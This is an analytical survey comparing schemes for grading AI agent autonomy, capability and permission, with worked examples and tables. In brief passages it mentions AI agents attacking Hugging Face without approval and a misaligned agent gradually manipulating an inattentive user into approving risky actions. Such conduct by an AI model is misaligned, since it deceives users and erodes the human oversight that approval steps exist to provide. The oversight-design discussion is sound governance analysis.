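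The separation between autonomy levels and AGI levels is weakest at the top of the autonomy scale. Morris and colleagues call the two "correlated", and their table lists which AGI levels go with each autonomy level. These pairings are predictions with no measurements behind them, and some simple systems already contradict them. Airport shuttles have driven themselves for decades, and the file-deleting script runs alone for years, but the table reserves full autonomy for general systems at the Exceptional level or above. Morris and colleagues also expect a fully self-driving car, their own example, to count as an Exceptional or Superhuman narrow system, yet no narrow system appears in the row for full autonomy. The row makes sense if Level 5 means full autonomy over the wide range of work that a personal assistant does, but in that case the autonomy scale includes generality.

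Some of the examples also reflect how much expertise the AI contributes, which is a matter of capability. The table puts protein folding at Level 4, where the AI leads and people help. But AlphaFold predicts a structure only when someone gives it a sequence, which fits Level 2, where the AI has a substantial role "only when invoked by a human". A much worse program with the same interface would presumably be placed lower on the scale, although it would act just as independently.

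Level 5 presupposes good behaviour as well. Morris and colleagues say their definition implies that a fully autonomous AI "can act in an aligned fashion without continuous human oversight", where aligned means in keeping with what people intend, and that it knows when to consult them. The same row of the table lists misalignment among the example risks. Both can be true if Level 5 means that people trust a system to be aligned and may be wrong. But then a system that acts entirely alone and is not aligned has no level. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 acted without anyone's approval, and a scale of autonomy should include them. Level 5 works better as a statement of when full autonomy would be appropriate than as a description of how autonomous a system is.

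A narrower link between ability and autonomy is easier to accept. Morris and colleagues suggest that Levels 3 to 5 may only work well if a system has certain metacognitive and social skills, such as learning when to ask a person for help and modelling what people think. This ties autonomy to particular skills, which a system could lack even if it knew a great deal of chemistry and law.

Later writers have not always kept the matrix and the autonomy table apart. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, DeepMind's scheme treats autonomy as "a central axis of both capability and risk", but the scheme's capability matrix has no axis for autonomy.

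DeepMind's newer framework has no autonomy scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Morris and two others from the earlier team, divides general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. It summarises the 2023 levels as an argument that systems should be both highly capable and highly general, without mentioning the autonomy table. It also quotes a description of AGI from a 2007 book that included "autonomous self-control", but none of the ten faculties corresponds to it directly.

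The framework still covers much of what a system needs to work unaided. Planning and goal setting come under executive functions, noticing one's own errors under metacognition, and operating a computer or using tools under generation. Burnell and colleagues also want to test a system together with its built-in tools, so the same model might score higher with a web browser than without one. They leave a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, and its performance in a particular deployment to separate evaluations, which they consider essential. A system with a given set of abilities would therefore get the same scores whether its owner had to approve every action or none. The framework separates capability from autonomy more cleanly than the 2023 table does, but only because it doesn't try to measure permitted or actual autonomy.

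### One agent at five levels

Feng and colleagues define each level of autonomy by what the user does. To show that the level is up to the developer, they imagine one agent and keep its model, tools and surroundings fixed. The agent can browse the web, operate other programs, run code and write documents, and it shares a computer with its user. The user wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

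At Level 1 the user is an operator. The user decides to start with published reports and opens a search engine, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when asked. Later the user downloads data and opens a code editor to chart it, and the agent offers to complete lines of code. The agent may be able to plan the whole project, but it leaves the planning to the user.

At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the work. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user develops hypotheses and analyses the data. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent gets stuck in a loop or cites papers that don't exist, the user can take over its part.

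The user becomes a consultant at Level 3. The agent plans the project and does most of it, but asks the user which areas of the literature deserve more attention and whether its references look reliable. A user who wants to see the research questions before any data analysis can say so, and the agent removes the analysis from its plan. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to edit the work or take it over.

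At Level 4 the user only approves. The agent displays its plan without asking for an opinion, and chooses the datasets itself. It contacts the user when it needs a password or an access key, and again to confirm the format it has picked for the final report. A Level 3 agent might instead have asked what the user wanted from the report.

The user is an observer at Level 5. The agent goes from the original request to a finished report, with code and charts, and works around any obstacle by itself. The user can read the agent's activity log and switch the agent off, but cannot give it further instructions.

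| Level and user's role | Controls the user must have | Examples as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Operator | Does the planning, and calls on the agent or approves its actions | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 Collaborator | Can take over at any point and see shared progress | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 Consultant | Can give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4 Approver | Approves consequential actions and can set which ones need approval | Devin, Manus |
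| 5 Observer | Has an emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The comparison is a thought experiment, so it shows that a developer could make these choices but not how well each version would work. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) similarly varied the autonomy of a working agent that wrote messages for people in an experiment. In one condition, the participant had to approve or edit every message before it went out. In another, the agent sent every message and the participant could only watch. In a third, intermediate condition, the agent acted mostly on its own but relied on the participant for critical decisions. The experimenters could treat autonomy as a setting and study what people thought of it.

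Feng and colleagues' scale combines how much an agent needs its user with how much the user can intervene. A user can edit the agent's work freely at Level 2, can only request changes at Level 3, and can only switch the agent off at Level 5. Need and control don't have to change together. Suppose an agent can work for a month without help, but its user can rewrite the plan or take over at any moment. The agent's independence suggests Level 5, even though its user has the kind of control the scale describes at Level 2. Morris and colleagues cite Ben Shneiderman's view that high levels of automation can coexist with high levels of human control. If he is right, even a scale for autonomy alone merges two separate things.

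The definition of a user also includes other AI agents. An agent that must get a second AI's approval before every action is therefore at Level 1, even if no person ever sees what either of them does. This is useful for engineers who want to know how the agents in a system depend on one another. Anyone assessing how much human oversight there is must first find out whether the user is a person or another AI.

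The five roles are also hard to match with other scales. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, required at least Level 2 for inclusion. It treated Level 2 as equivalent to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's intermediate autonomy level, at which a system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. That description sounds much more like Level 4, where the user approves consequential actions, than like Level 2, where user and agent plan and work together. The messaging experiment also took its intermediate condition from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition, and compared it with systems that turn to the user only when they detect a risk.

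### Certificates and the assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specifications and its environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit organisation such as METR, or a company. A developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which set out arguments and evidence that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer would then run private tests and grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case.

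Other developers could read the certificate before connecting their own agents to the certified one. A team of only Level 1 agents would be stuck, because each would be waiting for instructions, while a team of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or debug it. Testers could also use the certificate to decide what to focus on, such as long-term planning in a Level 5 agent or the parts that determine when a Level 3 agent consults the user.

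A change to the agent or its surroundings would invalidate the certificate. For example, Feng and colleagues note that a new tool for altering a database creates more situations in which the agent may need to ask for approval. This condition is sensible, but it limits their claim that autonomy is independent of capability. A developer can choose the rule "ask before consequential actions", but that rule may produce different behaviour after an upgrade to the model or its tools.

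They call their test for finding an agent's level an "assisted evaluation". The agent first works without help and earns Level 5 if it reaches a chosen success threshold on every task. Otherwise, a standby user gives approvals and rejections, as at Level 4, and then, if needed, advice, as at Level 3. Once the agent succeeds, a log of what the user did determines its level. An agent may need five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

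The result depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose an agent succeeds 82 per cent of the time alone, 88 per cent with approvals, and 96 per cent with advice. It is at Level 5 with a threshold of 80 per cent, Level 4 with 85 per cent, and Level 3 with 95 per cent. The levels differ only because the threshold changes, since the agent's design is the same in each case.

The test does pick up design in some cases. Suppose a developer builds a very able agent to stop and wait for approval before it spends money. If nobody responds in the first round, the agent never finishes. It succeeds once someone is there to approve, so the test correctly places it at Level 4. But an error-prone agent with no built-in stops can also end up at Level 4 or lower. The result is in effect the lower of two levels, the one the design allows and the one the agent's ability supports. A Level 5 result is therefore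 fairly informative, since neither design nor ability prevents the agent from finishing alone. A Level 3 result could mean either that the developer built the agent to consult people or that it isn't good enough to do without them.

Feng and colleagues say an autonomy evaluation should measure how much user involvement an agent requests, which depends mostly on its behaviour, but the test they describe finds the minimum involvement it needs to succeed, which depends mostly on its ability. An error-prone agent that never consults anyone might therefore get a Level 3 result because advice improves its work. If the issuer relied on that result, the certificate would lead other developers to expect the agent to consult its user, when it actually carries on without asking. The issuer would have to check separately whether the agent asks, and could use the autonomy case to do so.

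Other researchers more openly treat autonomy as a measure of ability. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define it as the limit of an agent's performance on tasks of increasing complexity, and use it to advise people on how to work with agents. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) scores autonomy from 1 to 5 and gives a 1 to work the agent did not complete, so an agent that worked all night without contacting anyone and failed would score 1. These measures may be right for someone deciding whether to delegate a job, but they would be a poor guide to whether the agent acts without approval.

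The amount of help an agent needs also depends on the task. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with people, excludes any task that an agent could complete identically alone, given the same information, tools and permissions. The remaining tasks all need a person to some extent, perhaps because only that person knows what the result is for. An assisted evaluation of such tasks would hardly ever produce a Level 5 result, however good the agent was.

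Researchers can study an agent's design without testing its ability. Staufer and colleagues used public documents, websites and demonstrations to describe 30 agents, including their autonomy levels and approval requirements, and ran no experiments or benchmarks. These sources show what the developers built, or at least what they say they built, but not whether an agent reliably stops at the points described in its documentation.

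*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on agents for chemistry, shows how to report design and ability separately. It adds two measures to its autonomy levels:

mandatory intervention rate = mandatory human checks ÷ consequential decisions

loop-completion rate = loops the agent completes ÷ loops it attempts

A loop is a cycle of work such as designing a molecule, testing it and using the result to improve the next design. Suppose one agent has no mandatory checks in 20 consequential decisions (an intervention rate of 0) and completes 12 of 20 loops (a completion rate of 0.6). Another has five checks in 20 decisions (0.25) and completes 19 of 20 loops (0.95). If approvals were enough to bring the first agent up to the threshold, an assisted evaluation could place both at Level 4. The separate rates would still distinguish the first agent, which has no built-in checks and often fails, from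 the second, which works well but has to stop for approval.

### Permission and capability at ExxonMobil

Zheng and colleagues' separate ratings for capability and permission each have five levels, from C1 to C5 and from A1 to A5.

| Level | What the agent can do (C) | What the agent may do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give a result when called, like a tool | Carry out a limited task each time a person calls it |
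| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions, like an adviser | Give advice, while people take all the actions |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a set task, like a junior operator | Carry out multi-step work under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal, like a senior operator | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single steps |
| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt an entire operation, like a plant manager | Make decisions within policies that people set in advance |

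Reviewers start from the highest permission level that the agent's capability allows and decide whether the risk is acceptable, based on the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable. If the risk is too high, they consider lower levels, down to A1. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to be at levels A1 to A3.

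One of the two deployed examples from Zheng and colleagues finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. A user types "find and fix data gaps", and a supervisor agent passes the work to specialised agents. One detects the gap, another reads the job logs to find the cause, and a third starts a job to fill in the missing data. Each specialised agent is at C3, and its chain of reasoning is usually only three or four steps long, because language models become less reliable over longer chains. Zheng and colleagues rate the combined system at C4 because it breaks a goal into parts and coordinates the work, which separate ratings of the agents would not show.

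ExxonMobil runs the system at A3, one level below its capability. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt downstream data, introduce unnoticed errors, or waste computing power, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. The firm could also run the system at A2, where it would recommend repairs and people would carry them out, and could move between A2 and A3 without reassessing its capability. Zheng and colleagues call the gap between capability and permission "a deliberate governance choice".

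Their reasons for choosing A3 are in tension. They say A3 is safe enough because people can check the system's output against reliable data and reverse its repairs, but they also warn that A4 is not safe enough because of silent corruption. These claims can both be true if the supervisor notices a bad repair before other systems use the data, so the safety of A3 depends on how carefully the supervisor checks the repairs.

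The second example is a system that helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It searches databases, interprets drawings and calculates equipment sizes, which puts it at C3, but ExxonMobil allows it only to advise (A2). Engineers can't reverse the choice of a wrongly sized part once it is in a well, and they often have no independent record to check the system's conclusions against. As with the data system, its autonomy is one level below its capability, though Zheng and colleagues say this gap isn't always necessary.

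The scheme's text and table may conflict on how much freedom a less capable system can have. The table limits each system to the permission level with the same number as its capability level, so a C1 system can't go above A1. The text says that an organisation may give a less capable system greater freedom within a tight scope. This contradicts the table if "greater" means above the table's limit, but not if it means greater than a more capable system has. For example, a C3 agent at A3 has more freedom than a C4 agent at A2, and both are within the table's limits.

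The file-deleting script shows why someone might want to exceed that limit. It is at C1 at best, so under the table it could run only when a person calls it. But its owner can sensibly let it run every night, because it does one predictable thing in one folder. The table also lists isolated manufacturing systems at C1, although machines in a closed production line can run for hours with nobody starting each action. Limiting permission by capability is reasonable when a job requires judgement, but a job that requires none can be made safer by a tight scope than by a more capable system.

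The script doesn't fit the permission levels well either, because they also rise in scope, from a single task at A1 to an entire organisation at A5. A system that does one small task with no human involvement matches A1 in scope and A5 in independence. Independence also doesn't increase at every level, since an A1 agent is allowed to carry out a limited task while an A2 agent is only allowed to advise. Zheng and colleagues successfully separate capability from permission, but their permission scale still includes some generality.

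The capability scale also has no separate measure of how often an agent is right. It rises with the kinds of work the agent can do, such as planning or coordinating tools, so two C4 agents could have very different error rates. Reviewers would have to account for this when they assess the risk, and Zheng and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much reviewers' judgements vary.

*ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, would make a robot's permission to act autonomously depend on its record. It describes capability as a property of the system, and permission as a relation between the system and its setting. A robot that is allowed to work alone in a warehouse doesn't automatically have permission to work alone in a care home, even though its capability is the same in both. To earn a higher autonomy level, a robot must complete more supervised hours with fewer human interventions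 and show that its fallback behaviour works. Because the decision takes reliability into account, a simple machine with a good record could earn more autonomy than a sophisticated one with a poor record.

### How far autonomy is a design decision

Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy can be "a deliberate design decision" that developers make separately from decisions about capability. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which concerns software for regulated settings, adopts this claim and treats agency and autonomy as properties that vary independently. The ExxonMobil data system is good evidence for Feng and colleagues' claim, since the firm could run the same system at A2 or A3. The claim is strongest for permitted autonomy, because an owner can always require more approvals, and can remove them without making the agent more capable.

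The middle levels are harder to choose freely because they depend on the agent's judgement. A Level 3 agent has to know what its user can usefully contribute and when to ask, and a Level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list these as open questions, and suggest that a user may need a period of training with a Level 3 agent before it becomes fully useful. Levels 1 and 5 are simpler, since a developer can block every action until someone approves it at Level 1 and block none at Level 5. An agent that can't tell a risky payment from a routine one may have a Level 4 design and still make the risky payment without asking. The user can list in advance the actions that need approval, but this only helps in situations the user has thought of.

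A design also has to work when the agent does something unexpected. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's capability, the role its instructions give it and the authority its owner grants it. A general-purpose model instructed to act as a research analyst may still be able to place a financial order if it has the right tool. The instructions steer its behaviour, but they don't by themselves create an enforced limit. Writing "always consult the user" in an agent's instructions is therefore a weaker safeguard than making the payment system reject any order that a person hasn't approved.

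People can also undermine an agent's design. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if human approvals are a formality, an agent's actual autonomy is higher than the level set in its configuration or the firm's policy. How well approval works depends on the reviewer's workload, the design of the screen and familiarity with the task. Feng and colleagues share this concern and add that a misaligned agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. In either case the agent still asks before it acts, so a person would appear to be in control from both its documentation and its code.

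The financial-services paper would therefore look for evidence in how people review the agent's proposals, including how long they take and how often they edit or reject one. To check that reviewers are still paying attention, testers would slip harmless but materially wrong proposals in among the real ones and see whether the reviewers notice. The testers would block any resulting actions before they take effect.

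## Profiles in place of levels

DeepMind's matrix and autonomy table give each system separate ratings for capability, generality and autonomy. Some researchers go further and describe a system by a profile, a longer set of scores with no overall rank. The argument for profiles is that any single scale of levels will misplace some systems. Engineers working on robots and other automated machinery made similar arguments long before language-model agents existed, and some wanted to abandon levels altogether.

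### Four scores for an AI agent

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions of an agent that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024. They settle on four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy and generality have roughly their usual meanings. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and change it. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the agent can form or pursue, with examples ranging from turning off a light to choosing the right interest rate for a national economy. A goal is more complex if it takes more steps, offers more choices at each step, or requires the agent to balance several aims.

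Each property has six grades, from 0 to 5. For three of the properties, a single description defines each grade.

| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its user dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates a single task | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
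| 3 | Does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Several different domains |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Every human cognitive task |

Efficacy (E) combines judgements of how much the agent can change its environment and how much that environment matters. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it acts on material objects directly.

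| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | E0 | E0 | E0 |
| Constrained | E1 | E2 | E3 |
| Intermediate | E2 | E3 | E4 |
| Comprehensive | E3 | E4 | E5 |

For any agent that can act at all, a step down or to the right adds one grade. An agent with slight control over real machinery and one with complete control over a simulation therefore both get E3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grades as rough guides to potential impact and risk, and say the weighting may need to change for particular uses. But efficacy is itself a merged scale within the profile, and it has the usual fault of such scales. An inspector who knows only that a system is at E3 can't tell whether to check for unsafe machinery or for bad advice.

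Efficacy also overlaps with autonomy, so one change in a system's permissions can raise both scores, even though they are supposed to describe different things. A medical system that suggests diagnoses to a doctor works in a mediated environment. If the hospital lets it treat patients directly through connected devices, the environment becomes physical and the efficacy score rises. Its autonomy probably rises too, because the doctor no longer reviews its decisions.

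Software that acts online is hard to place in any of the three environments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that makes trades worth millions of dollars. The trading agent isn't in a simulation, doesn't need a human intermediary and doesn't act on physical objects. This gap is serious because many current agents work mostly this way.

Another problem is that an agent can score higher on their autonomy scale just by being broader, because the grades depend on how many tasks it automates. They adapted the scale from the driving levels. Driving consists of a short, fixed list of jobs, so it is clear what it means for a car to do all of them, but a general-purpose agent has no such list. The file-deleting script automates a single task, so it would seem to rate A1 however long it runs alone. The profile scores generality separately, but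 breadth still affects the autonomy score.

None of the four scores directly measures how well a system performs. Goal complexity comes closest, because an agent needs skill to manage many subgoals. Generality also requires some mastery of each task. But a program that played Go like a good amateur could have nearly the same profile as AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman Go program. Comparing the two would require an added score for performance, like the one in DeepMind's matrix.

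### Ranking four profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems: AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as a web browser, and Waymo's self-driving car. All date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably get higher grades.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A3 | E1 | GC2 | G1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | A2 | E2 | GC3 | G3 |
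| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A3 | E3 | GC4 | G3 |
| Waymo | A4 | E4 | GC4 | G2 |

Three of the six possible pairs have a clear ranking, with one system at least as high on every score and higher on at least one. Waymo's car is higher than AlphaGo on all four scores. Claude equals AlphaGo on autonomy and ChatGPT on generality, and is higher than each on the other three scores.

In each of the other three pairs, each system scores higher than the other on at least one property. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT but scores lower on the other three properties. ChatGPT is more general than Waymo's car but scores lower on the other three. Claude is also more general than the car, but it scores the same on goal complexity and lower on autonomy and efficacy.

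A ladder with no ties has to rank all six pairs. Five orders are consistent with the three clear results, and Waymo's car is at the top in some and second from the bottom in another. The profiles give no reason to prefer any of the five, so a designer who picks one has to decide which properties matter most.

Adding up the scores doesn't avoid this decision. The totals are 7 for AlphaGo, 10 for ChatGPT, 13 for Claude and 14 for Waymo's car, but if generality counts three times as much as each other score, Claude leads the car by 19 to 18. Adding the scores also treats the step from A2 to A3 as equal to the step from G2 to G3, which nobody has shown. Benchmark designers face the same difficulty when they average many test results into one index. Molina (2026) notes in *What Is an Intelligent System?* that there is no consensus on which tasks to include or how to weight them.

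The conflicting rankings of AlphaGo and ChatGPT depend on a doubtful autonomy rating. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo A3 because it plays without oversight, although people start and end the games and deal with technical problems. Since playing Go is a single task, A1 fits the wording of the scale at least as well. If AlphaGo were rated A1 or A2, it would not be ahead of ChatGPT on anything, and ChatGPT would clearly rank higher. The two conflicts that involve Waymo's car are more secure, because they depend only on whether a language model can do more kinds of work than a car can.

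Profiles are most useful for choosing safeguards, because each score bears on a different safeguard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for an A1 agent, while an A4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Higher efficacy calls for stricter safety measures, especially if the agent acts on the physical world. Higher goal complexity makes it harder to check whether an agent is doing what people want. A tester can compare an agent's summary of a document with one that a person wrote, but has no such standard for a long plan that trades one aim against another. Generality affects whether rules for a single industry are enough. By these criteria, Waymo's car needs close monitoring and thorough road-safety checks, while a general-purpose agent may need rules that cover many industries, a difference that a single ranking wouldn't show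 a regulator.

A safe limit for one score can also depend on the others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are entirely contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned. An agent running unsupervised in a simulation might meet these conditions, but one running a power grid would not.

The scores apply to an agent in a particular setting, so they don't carry over to every product that uses the same model. A developer can change the profile by adding tools, memory or better reasoning, and efficacy can rise sharply when a company builds an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave open how large a change has to be before the result should count as a different agent. They favour reassessing each deployment regularly, which would be more accurate than one rating per model but more expensive.

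### How robotics moved away from a single scale

In 2000 Sheridan, who had helped devise the ten-level automation scale of 1978, worked with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens to divide automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level, rather than the whole system having one, so their model amounts to a profile of autonomy alone. For example, a warning system might collect and analyse radar data automatically but leave the choice of action to an air traffic controller.

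NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) extended the idea beyond autonomy. NIST, the US standards institute, sponsored a working group of government laboratories, military users and contractors. The group first called its central concept "levels of autonomy" but changed this to "contextual autonomous capability". To explain the change, it gave the example of a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash. The group didn't think this was enough to make the machine highly autonomous, because washing clothes is a simple job in a simple environment.

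The group therefore described each robot or unmanned vehicle by three scores: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. Human independence corresponds to autonomy. Its measures include the share of mission time an operator spends interacting with the system, the share of the planning that people do, and the operator's workload. For environmental complexity, the group proposed a ratio:

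environmental complexity = possible choices ÷ choices that meet the mission's objectives

The ratio is 1 in an open field where every direction is acceptable, 4 if a vehicle can turn in four directions and only one is acceptable, and infinite when no choice is acceptable. The group recognised that the ratio does not measure how hard a correct choice is to carry out. For example, a vehicle crossing a bridge may have a ratio of 1 whether the bridge is wide or barely wider than the vehicle's wheels.

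The group considered averaging the three scores into one index, but thought the result would probably be too simple to convey what a system can do. It compared three possible designs.

| Design | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Second | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |

A buyer who wanted a robot for simple patrols with little supervision would probably choose the second design, and one who needed complex work in an easy environment would choose the third. The group left open whether the total of 15 meant anything useful.

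An average can mislead even within one score. Mission complexity includes both perception and tactical behaviour, and a robot that perceives its surroundings poorly can't carry out complex tactics, however well it plans. NIST suggests using the lower result in such cases. The three scores also overlap, since difficult surroundings make a mission harder. The group once considered merging the mission and environment scores, but most members preferred to keep them apart.

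The workshops didn't settle whether the scores should be absolute or relative to a type of system. On an absolute scale, an ant has the same human independence as a fully autonomous vehicle, because it acts without human help. A large ground vehicle can cross a wide ditch that stops a small one, but it can't cross a narrow bridge that the small one can, so which vehicle has more difficulty can change within a few metres of the same landscape. Adding more scores doesn't solve this problem, because each score still depends on which tasks and places the testers choose.

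### The case against levels of any kind

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a US Defense Science Board task force, recommended that the Department of Defense stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. The task force of retired officers, technologists and academics had heard from several organisations that wanted such levels to guide new designs, but it unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the military's real problems. The board gives independent advice, so the recommendation was not official policy.

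*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) quotes the board's reasons. Sheridan's levels described how people and a computer share work, but readers often took them for stages of development. Those readers assumed that people hand over a complete task at once, that a vehicle operates at a single level, and that each level is harder to build than the one below. In practice a mission involves many functions, some running at the same time, and people and computers may divide each one differently. A drone might keep itself steady without help while one person chooses its route and another decides whether it may fire, so no single level describes the drone.

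*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presents the board's alternative as a framework with three facets, the first being "cognitive echelon", or scope of control. An essay in *Technology and Society* makes a related complaint that the driving levels are a poor roadmap because they point in one direction without regard to whether the destination is desirable.

Bradshaw and colleagues split autonomy into self-sufficiency (the ability to manage alone) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). These are close to unaided ability and permitted autonomy, and a mismatch in either direction causes trouble. NASA engineers managed the early Mars rovers closely because a failure would have been so costly, which left some of the rovers' abilities unused. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake is over-trust, when people give a machine more freedom than it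 can handle. A single level can't show either mistake, because each is a mismatch between two quantities.

They also object that it isn't always clear which of two actions is more autonomous. They add that levels make different kinds of work look equivalent and simultaneous activities look sequential, and give designers little help in building a machine that works well with people. The difficulty of ordering actions by autonomy is a strong argument for profiles, but most of the other objections apply to profiles too. A designer who learns that an agent is at A3 rather than A4 still doesn't know how the agent should explain itself to its user.

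Their deepest objection is that autonomy is an idealised description of how a machine, its work and its situation interact, not a property of the machine itself. An ordinary thermostat manages well by itself in a house but wouldn't work outdoors in an Antarctic winter. If they are right, a profile of "Claude" or "Waymo" is incomplete unless it specifies the task and the conditions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could accept much of this, since they also want to reassess agents for each deployment. The two sides disagree about whether a score is worth having once the deployment is specified. It probably is for someone comparing many agents, but it matters less to an engineer working on one.

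Another dispute is whether autonomy and human control are opposites. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, an agent can gain autonomy only if people direct or oversee it less often or less strongly. Shneiderman argued in 2020 that automation and human control can both be high, and gave each its own dimension. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically while the photographer decides what to shoot and when. The two positions are compatible if Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mean the control people exercise and Shneiderman means the control available to them. A user who can stop or redirect an agent at any moment but seldom does has a lot of control available and exercises little of it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scores don't record this difference, although it matters a great deal when something goes wrong.

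### Choosing the scores

Supporters of profiles don't agree on which scores to include. *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent's September 2026 compendium, collects tests under five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which means staying consistent across memory, context and intent. Three of these roughly match Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy, autonomy and goal complexity. Their scheme has no direct counterpart to learning or temporal coherence, and the compendium has none to their fourth score, generality. An agent that improves with experience but does only one job would do well on the compendium's learning tests but score low on generality in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme.

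The compendium's advantage is that it links each dimension to existing tests with definite formulas. Under environmental interaction, for example, it includes a measure of how efficiently an agent finds its way to a goal:

navigation score = average over attempts of success × (shortest distance ÷ distance travelled)

Success is 1 if the agent arrives and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that arrives twice, once by the shortest route and once by a route twice as long, scores (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.75. Another measure in the same dimension covers tool use. An agent gains a point for the best use of a tool, loses one for misuse and loses half a point for ignoring a better tool. Testers divide the total by the number of opportunities. With seven good uses, two misuses and one missed tool in ten opportunities, the score is 0.45.

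These results are far more precise than a grade such as "intermediate impact", but there are many of them. A household robot may be good at navigation and never call a software tool, while an office agent may be good at calling software tools and never navigate. Anyone giving each a single score for environmental interaction would have to decide how much navigation and tool use should each count. Pittman describes an earlier scheme, by Hrabia and colleagues in 2015, that scores adaptation, perception and action, planning, reasoning, learning and decision making, and then combines the scores into a single number for autonomy.

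Two researchers can use the same name for a dimension and mean different things by it. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* (2024) describes "autonomy" as ambiguous in human-robot interaction, where many papers apply the word to every robot of a general type. Two profiles are comparable only if they use the same definitions and tests, which a shared level scheme at least imposes.

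### The need for cut-off points

One practical objection to profiles is that a set of scores doesn't show when a legal or contractual duty begins. That requires a yes or no, which is also one argument for a single ladder. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, an undated reference page, says one reason to grade autonomy is that different regulations might apply at different levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves note that regulation of self-driving vehicles has typically used one scheme and adjusted its guidance to the vehicle's level. An official who learns that an agent is at A3, E3, GC4 and G3 can't say whether it needs a licence until somebody decides which scores count and how high they must be to require one.

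A regulator can set thresholds on the scores, but the choice of threshold makes a large difference. Three possible rules for extra monitoring would affect the four systems as follows.

| Rule | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of at least 3 | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Total of at least 10 | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Covered |
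| Autonomy and efficacy both at least 3 | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered |

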